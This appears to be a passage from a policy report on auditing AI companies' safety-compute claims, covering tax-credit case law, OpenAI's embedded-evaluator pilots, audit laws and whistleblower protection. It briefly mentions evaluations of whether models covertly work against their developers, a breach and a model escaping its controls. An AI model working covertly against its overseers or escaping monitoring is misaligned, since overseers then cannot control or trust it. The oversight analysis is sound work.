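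The burden of proof matters even more. Little Sandy lost because it couldn't prove its claim, and nobody had to prove that its employees had done no research. If OpenAI had the same burden for its 2023 pledge, Jason Kwon's three sentences to the senators would count for very little. But an unproven claim may still be true, so an auditor who finds no records should report that the company hasn't supported its label, and call the label false only if there is evidence against it.

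The 20 percent penalty is weaker than it looks. Siemer avoided it because the company had relied in good faith on competent accountants. So did the Georges, according to Federal Tax Procedure's *Tax Court Finds Reasonable Cause to Rely Upon alliantgroup Research Credit Advice* (2026). The Tax Court upheld a penalty against Little Sandy. Even without this defence, the penalty deters little if audits are rare. If a company claims $100 it isn't entitled to and the IRS checks one claim in ten, the company gains $88 on average, because it keeps the $100 nine times in ten and otherwise repays it with $20 on top. Deliberate fraud carries much heavier penalties but is harder to prove. A law against false safety labels would have the same problem unless somebody checked the labels often.

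### Objections to the tax model

According to the accounting firm Plante Moran (2024), taxpayers' concerns about the paperwork led the IRS to delay the mandatory project details until the 2026 tax year. Another accounting firm, Sensiba, warned that small claims might not be worth the effort, especially for companies that can't divide wages by component. This objection is weaker for compute at a large AI company, where software already records every job, than for staff time, since researchers would have to keep records that they don't need for their work.

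Companies can also write records to satisfy the auditor. R&D World's *IRS R&D tax credit changes coming* recommends having a specialist compile a "substantiation dossier" every month to show that the research meets the IRS's rules. A monthly file is better evidence than one written years later, but its author's job is still to make the claim pass. If safety audits became routine, alignment teams would probably learn to put a hypothesis and a mention of misalignment in every project charter. Auditors should therefore give more weight to records that researchers used in their own work, such as messages about a failed test or the code changes that followed it.

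People still dispute what counts as experimentation, even though the law defines it. In 1998 the government proposed a four-step test that included recording the results. Commentators objected that it didn't suit some kinds of commercial research, and the IRS and the Treasury made the steps optional and dropped the specific recording requirement. Courts have since moved back towards something similar, and in both Buch and Brennan they looked for a hypothesis that the company tests and refines. The accounting firm EY (2023) thinks Brennan's "scientific method" standard may conflict with the regulations, which depend more on the facts of each case.

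Judges have also disagreed about how to apply the 80 percent rule. A Texas court once allowed the expenses for two of another shipbuilder's six vessels largely because the vessels were new, and Brennan rejected that reasoning. He also disagreed with the Tax Court, which had held that building a test model could never be part of experimentation. He held that it could if the company used the model to evaluate alternatives.

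The same question arises in safety research. If a team deliberately trains a misaligned model to see whether its tests catch the problem, the training seems to be part of the experiment, and the compute should count. If the team studies a model the company had already trained for customers, the original training shouldn't count. This distinction follows fairly directly from Brennan's ruling, and an auditor could adopt it without waiting for a law on safety labels.

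The tax tests are a poor guide to whether research is about safety. Research must have a business purpose to pass, so work on controlling future systems could fail while product work passes. InstructGPT would probably pass easily, since it improved a product that customers already used and its researchers compared several methods. The weak-to-strong experiments had a clear question, a measure and repeated attempts to improve the result, but no product. OpenAI would have to argue that the method was a technique for use in its business. Siemer's wheat hybrids project failed partly because the judge couldn't identify any product or process that it was meant to improve.

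Whether work qualifies for the credit also depends little on its effect. An experiment can qualify even if it fails, and the size of the technical advance doesn't matter. That standard seems right for safety research too, because a failed method can teach researchers something important, but it wouldn't satisfy anyone who classifies work by effect.

The experimentation test can still help an auditor decide whether work labeled "safety research" is research. Tax law excludes routine quality control but accepts tests of whether a design is appropriate. An auditor could use this distinction to remove routine monitoring and security work from a company's safety research figure before reading the project charters.

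## Who may inspect the records since autumn 2026

Very few outsiders can demand an AI company's records to check its safety labels, the way the IRS can demand records to check a research credit. The company invited most of the outsiders who see its internal records. In November 2026 OpenAI invited four organisations to examine models, code and training data, and some of them can also talk to staff. But the published descriptions of their access don't mention budgets, staff lists or compute allocation logs.

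### The four agreements

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a company with some of the access its employees have. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for them in September. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, complained that outsiders had often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model itself.

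Outsiders had some access earlier. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had given outside testers early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training) of its o3 model. But those testers were not working inside the company.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced the new agreements on 16 November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the evaluators get "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include OpenAI's code and technical documents, model checkpoints, training and test data, monitoring systems, and talks with the staff who do the work. Each evaluator gets only what its task requires.

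| Evaluator | What it examines | What it may see |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, records of changes to training, monitoring systems and the behaviour they flagged |
| METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Checkpoints, samples of the model's behaviour in training and tests, and monitoring records, all from that run |
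| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that a system is safe |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | What happens inside models during training | Model internals, which it analyses with its own software |

These are short pilots. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, and hopes to return in early 2027 for a longer assessment that would cover how test results affect decisions to release a model.

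The evaluators also differ in independence. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce accepts no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing and equipment and must approve the staff Transluce sends. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models. thezvi thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work. A public audit needs an evaluator that writes mainly for the public, though Goodfire's work may still be useful to OpenAI.

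### Redactions and statements by staff

OpenAI has loosened its terms over the year. METR (2026) tested the model GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher into OpenAI to examine its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received 61 pages and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators had no right to disclose the redactions on their own.

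Apollo's new agreement lets OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This restriction offers limited protection because most embarrassing facts about a company's internal work are also confidential. Apollo's right to explain how redactions affect its conclusions is probably more useful. If Apollo reports that OpenAI withheld the evidence for a finding, readers at least know they are taking it on trust.

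Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee also hears disputes over access that Transluce can't settle with OpenAI's executives.

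Apollo can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose a researcher tells Apollo that her alignment team got a third of the chips it asked for. Apollo would need the compute log or the team's budget requests to confirm this, but neither is on the list of records it may see. So it would have to ask OpenAI to attest to the figure. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it couldn't publish the figure.

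The rule has some justification, because employees can be wrong and an outsider may misunderstand them. But it puts the company in charge of confirming statements that its own records could settle. It also works only if the conversations take place, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo may speak only to authorised employees whom OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names.

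### Budgets, staff lists and compute logs

The published terms cover records of what models do, but almost nothing about what OpenAI spends. thezvi similarly complains that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. The 2023 compute pledge is one of those commitments.

None of the four has reported asking OpenAI for its compute records, so we can't conclude that OpenAI refused to open them. They specialise in model behaviour and chose their questions accordingly. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) describes Apollo's access as restricted to agreed models, periods and questions, so a request for OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets would fall outside it.

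The pilots could still help an auditor who gets the log. METR will have seen checkpoints and monitoring records from one very large training run and will know roughly when it took place. If the log OpenAI gives an auditor contains no job of that size in those weeks, the log is incomplete. An evaluator who knows which jobs OpenAI monitors could also help estimate how much of the computing that Mark Chen described as shifting "toward safety" went to monitoring.

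Transluce can also request more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI approved and what it declined. The amount of computing OpenAI uses for its alignment tests plausibly affects their quality, since a test that runs a model ten times will miss rare behaviour that 10,000 runs would catch. Transluce could therefore ask for the usage records of those tests without going far beyond its subject. Even a refusal would be informative, because it would be the first public record of OpenAI refusing an outsider such a log.

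OpenAI keeps making claims that somebody could check this way. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the "documented workweeks" of its Safety and Alignment area rose by 77 percent from January to September, through new hires and researchers moving over from other work. The summary of the findings gives no number of workweeks, so the rise could be, for example, from 200 to 354 or from 2,000 to 3,540. Some of the rise in documented weeks could also come from teams recording safety work more carefully after the July breach.

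The word does mean, though, that OpenAI has some record of how its researchers divide their weeks, which would help an auditor. An auditor could ask for the January and September entries, the rules OpenAI used to assign a week to an area, and the same figures for other areas. None of the four pilots includes this task.

### The promise of employee-like access

Critics who had hoped for much more compared the agreements with Altman's promise of 12 September. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report, quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. She said that the evaluators have "very narrow scopes", that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't pre-approved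 contacts Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's scope is narrower than the broad survey of misalignment METR had proposed. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, called the METR assessment extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step.

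The dispute escalated in early December. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". The article doesn't mention where he said this and includes no reply to it from OpenAI. If the quotation is right, the assignment became narrower after it was announced, because the announcement described four questions about training, testing, internal use and the detection of hidden reasoning.

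OpenAI says nobody has yet set standards for embedded evaluation. It told NPR that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a process for getting OpenAI to confirm what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, wrote that it was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. In its announcement, OpenAI said its protocols balance access, security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments.

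Those are reasons for starting small, but the critics are right that the pilots don't give employee-like access. Ordinary employees can read Slack and don't need the company's permission for each colleague they talk to.

But employee-like access wouldn't be enough to check a resource claim. One of Fortune's anonymous sources said in 2024 that even the Superalignment team never learned how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. Most employees at a large company have no reason to see supplier contracts or other teams' budgets. Slack would help an evaluator find complaints about compute and the names of the people who made the decisions, but the evaluator would also need the finance department's records. The evaluator would need less access than an employee to some things, such as unreleased models.

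Anthropic pledged before OpenAI did to embed evaluators with employee-level access. NPR's report of 18 November mentions that Anthropic said it would set up such a programme, but doesn't name the evaluators or describe the terms. In its account of Amodei's second essay, thezvi's weekly review *AI #197* mentions steps that Anthropic has taken on its own. Until the company publishes terms like Transluce's, outsiders can't tell whether its evaluators would see the records behind the 6 percent of research compute that it reported for safety in July, or the time records of the employees it has moved to safety work.

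### The White House Accord and the audit laws

OpenAI presents the pilots partly as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six technology companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported that the Accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The commitments are voluntary, and nobody can enforce them in court.

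OpenAI describes its duty under the Accord as agreeing to "independent assessments of our safety controls". Controls are measures such as a monitor that blocks an agent from reaching the internet, or a rule about who can approve a release. An auditor could find all of them in order whether OpenAI spent 1 percent or 30 percent of its compute on alignment research. So the Accord doesn't cover claims about resources unless a company counts its safety budget as a control and asks its auditor to test it.

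Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. OpenAI's four-year compute pledge ends on 5 July 2027, so the first Illinois audit would come about six months too late to affect whether the company keeps it, though auditors could still examine any surviving logs. Whether the audits help check resource claims also depends on what auditors have to test. If they test a company against its published safety framework, the audit would not cover a pledge made in a blog post unless the company added it to the framework.

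California's registry of auditors can help a company or the public choose a competent, independent auditor, but being listed doesn't entitle an auditor to see anyone's records.

The most ambitious proposal for such audits comes from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched in January 2026. *Frontier AI Auditing*, its founding paper, has 47 co-authors and defines four levels of assurance, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The lowest level involves an audit of a system over a limited time, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. For a compute claim, an auditor at the lowest level might check one quarter's log against one supplier's invoices. At the highest level, the auditor would receive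 the log as the scheduler writes it, which would largely prevent later changes to account tags.

### The EU code names compute

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) comes closest to addressing this question. Companies can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI and Anthropic have signed it. Measure 8.2 of its safety and security chapter commits signatories' management to overseeing the allocation of resources to the people responsible for managing systemic risks, meaning the large-scale risks of the most advanced models. The resources listed are staff, money, access to information and computing power.

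The list matches three of the records an auditor would want: staff lists, budgets and compute logs. But the code sets no percentage. It only requires resources appropriate to the risks, and a company with 1 percent of its compute on safety could argue that this is appropriate. The staff it covers also include risk managers and people who run tests and safeguards, so a company could meet the measure without any researchers working on how to align future systems.

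The AI Act lets the European Commission request documents and other information it needs to assess compliance, and fine companies that refuse or mislead it. The Commission could therefore ask a signatory how it decided that its resources were appropriate and request the log that supports the answer. The request would concern duties under the Act, not OpenAI's 2023 promise. Still, an allocation log that OpenAI gave the Commission would be a dated record held by an outsider, and an auditor could later compare it with whatever the company publishes. The public probably wouldn't see the log, since the Act protects trade secrets.

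### State attorneys general

OpenAI also has obligations from its 2025 restructuring, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the restructuring in return for 20 concessions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against the change. California's concessions are in a memorandum of understanding. The group considers the most important concession to be the requirement that directors consider only OpenAI's mission when making decisions about safety and security. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity.

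This covers the compute budget only if an allocation, such as giving the alignment team 2 percent instead of 10, counts as a safety decision. In that case the directors are not allowed to weigh it against the profits from using the chips for customers. OpenAI would presumably prefer to treat it as an ordinary business decision, which would let the directors consider those profits. The attorney general could test whether an allocation is a safety decision by asking for the board papers behind it, though a team's quarterly budget may never reach the board.

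A lawsuit could open more records. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, and ITPro reports that he described the Hugging Face breach as one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". He also accused the company of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. Evidence for that claim would include how the company divided its chips and staff. In litigation each side can demand relevant documents from the other, as in Musk's case against OpenAI. If Bonta's case gets that far, his lawyers could ask for the refused compute requests that Fortune's sources described. But they might not ask, and OpenAI could settle first or ask the judge to keep the budgets sealed.

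### Anthropic's share offering

A company that sells shares to the public must publish a registration statement describing its business and risks. cash.ch's *OpenAI schafft interne Umsatzziele nicht* puts the proceeds of Anthropic's November offering at about $107 billion. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the statement contained a material falsehood (one that a reasonable investor would care about). They don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them.

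This is a much stronger sanction than any attached to the 2023 pledge, but it has gaps when applied to safety labels. Courts usually treat phrases such as "we are committed to safety" as too vague to be false, whereas a company takes a legal risk if it states that 6 percent of its research compute went to safety work in a given week. Lawyers who draft these documents therefore have good reason to leave such figures out. Liability makes precise claims more believable but probably also less common.

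Damages also depend on the share price. Buyers can recover roughly the difference between what they paid, up to the offering price, and what the shares are worth when they sue. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they stood at nearly $121 in early December, so a buyer who proved a falsehood in the registration statement now would have no loss to recover. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US markets, could act even if buyers had lost nothing.

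Section 11 doesn't cover Amodei's announcement on 30 November of the transfer of more than 100 employees to safety and related projects, because he made it after the shares had begun trading. Rule 10b-5, the general rule against securities fraud, could cover it, but someone suing under that rule has to show that the company knew the claim was false or was reckless about it. An accurate count would be very hard to call fraud, even if the employees returned to their old teams after six weeks.

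The offering puts one more set of records under outside inspection. Anthropic's financial auditor checks what the company pays its cloud suppliers, which helps verify the total compute bill. The auditor has no duty to determine how much of that bill was for safety, but by checking the total it has already done part of the work needed to do so.

### Trade secrets and a signed calculation

Companies have good reasons not to hand over a full compute log. The log would show rivals how large the next model is, when training began and which research ideas got the most chips. It might also tell an attacker where the most valuable systems run. Reuters reported in October that AI companies worry about evaluators carrying proprietary information to competitors. During the summer pilot, OpenAI dealt with this by accompanying the visitors and giving them devices that stayed in the building. Its November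 protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

These precautions seem sensible, but they also weaken the case for secrecy, because an auditor who reads the log on a company's device in a guarded room can't easily carry it away. Some facts in the log also need less secrecy than others. A list of jobs with names and code is sensitive, but the share of compute that went to alignment over four years is hardly useful to a competitor, and Anthropic has already published a share of this kind for one week.

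An auditor could sign a statement about a calculation without publishing the data. The public would see the formula, the definition of safety research, the period and the result. For example, the formula might be the average compute used by listed alignment jobs divided by all the compute OpenAI had secured on 5 July 2023. If the listed jobs used an average of 6,200 H100-equivalents and the total was 50,000, the auditor would report 12 percent. The auditor should leave out the 6,200, because anyone could divide it by 12 percent to estimate the total the company wanted to hide.

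Accountants already do something similar, called an agreed-upon procedures engagement. The parties agree on the steps in advance, then the accountant carries them out and reports the findings without giving an overall opinion. An accountant could report that the log matched the suppliers' invoices to within 2 percent, that 60 chip-hours were picked at random from the alignment list, and that 55 of them belonged to jobs with a charter written before the first run. The accountant wouldn't have to decide what alignment research is. A technical evaluator such as Transluce could read the sampled charters and code and sign a separate statement on the labels.

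Cryptography could reduce what even the auditor sees. MINT Research describes tests in which secure computation, a way of calculating on data without revealing it, protected confidential material. Google DeepMind researchers wrote that in one arrangement "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The same idea could let an auditor's program add up a company's chip-hours by account tag and return only the totals. The program would not detect false entries in the log, so somebody would still have to compare the log with invoices and with the memories of people who worked there.

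### Staff as witnesses

Employees know things that aren't in any log, such as whether a project changed when its tag did. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to accept terms that barred them from criticising the company, and those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after they became public in May 2024. That August, in a post restating the compute pledge, Altman wrote that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees, as well as its right to cancel vested equity, which he said it had never used. Ordinary confidentiality agreements still cover things like compute budgets.

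In October 2026 three OpenAI safety researchers said the company had fired them. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the two outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, who doesn't judge whether the firings were justified, the ostensible reason was inappropriate sharing of information during an outside collaboration on safety. Passing on secrets can be a sound reason to dismiss someone, but outsiders can't tell whether that happened here without seeing the messages.

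Whoever was right, someone on Apollo's approved list who knows that OpenAI fired Korbak will probably hesitate to volunteer that her team got less compute than the company claimed. After the agreements came out, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing works only if auditors get employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job", and called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise". Another of the three, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors negotiate over small improvements in access during his last week. He said he asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised the access, and nobody had a good answer. The three are unhappy former employees, but their description of the limits matches what Transluce and Apollo published.

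Whistleblower law protects some staff who report a false safety claim. California's SB 53 bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the act, to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. A researcher who reports that a dangerous model escaped its controls fits that description fairly well, but one who reports that alignment got 1 percent of compute instead of the promised 5 percent may not. Breaking a voluntary promise isn't in itself a violation, and a small budget is hardly a specific danger.

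Securities law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud on shareholders, so Anthropic's staff gained this protection with the November offering. OpenAI isn't listed, but selling shares privately with false statements is also illegal, and cash.ch reports that the company is working on a $20 billion funding round. An OpenAI employee who told the SEC that the company had given investors in that round a false safety figure would have protection against retaliation, but much less protection for telling a journalist or Apollo.

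OpenAI could close part of that gap without waiting for a law. It could promise in writing not to punish anyone for answering an appointed auditor's questions about staffing, budgets or compute, and let the auditor choose interviewees from a coded staff list. The auditor could then ask the researchers behind the sampled jobs what they were working on and compare their answers with the charters.
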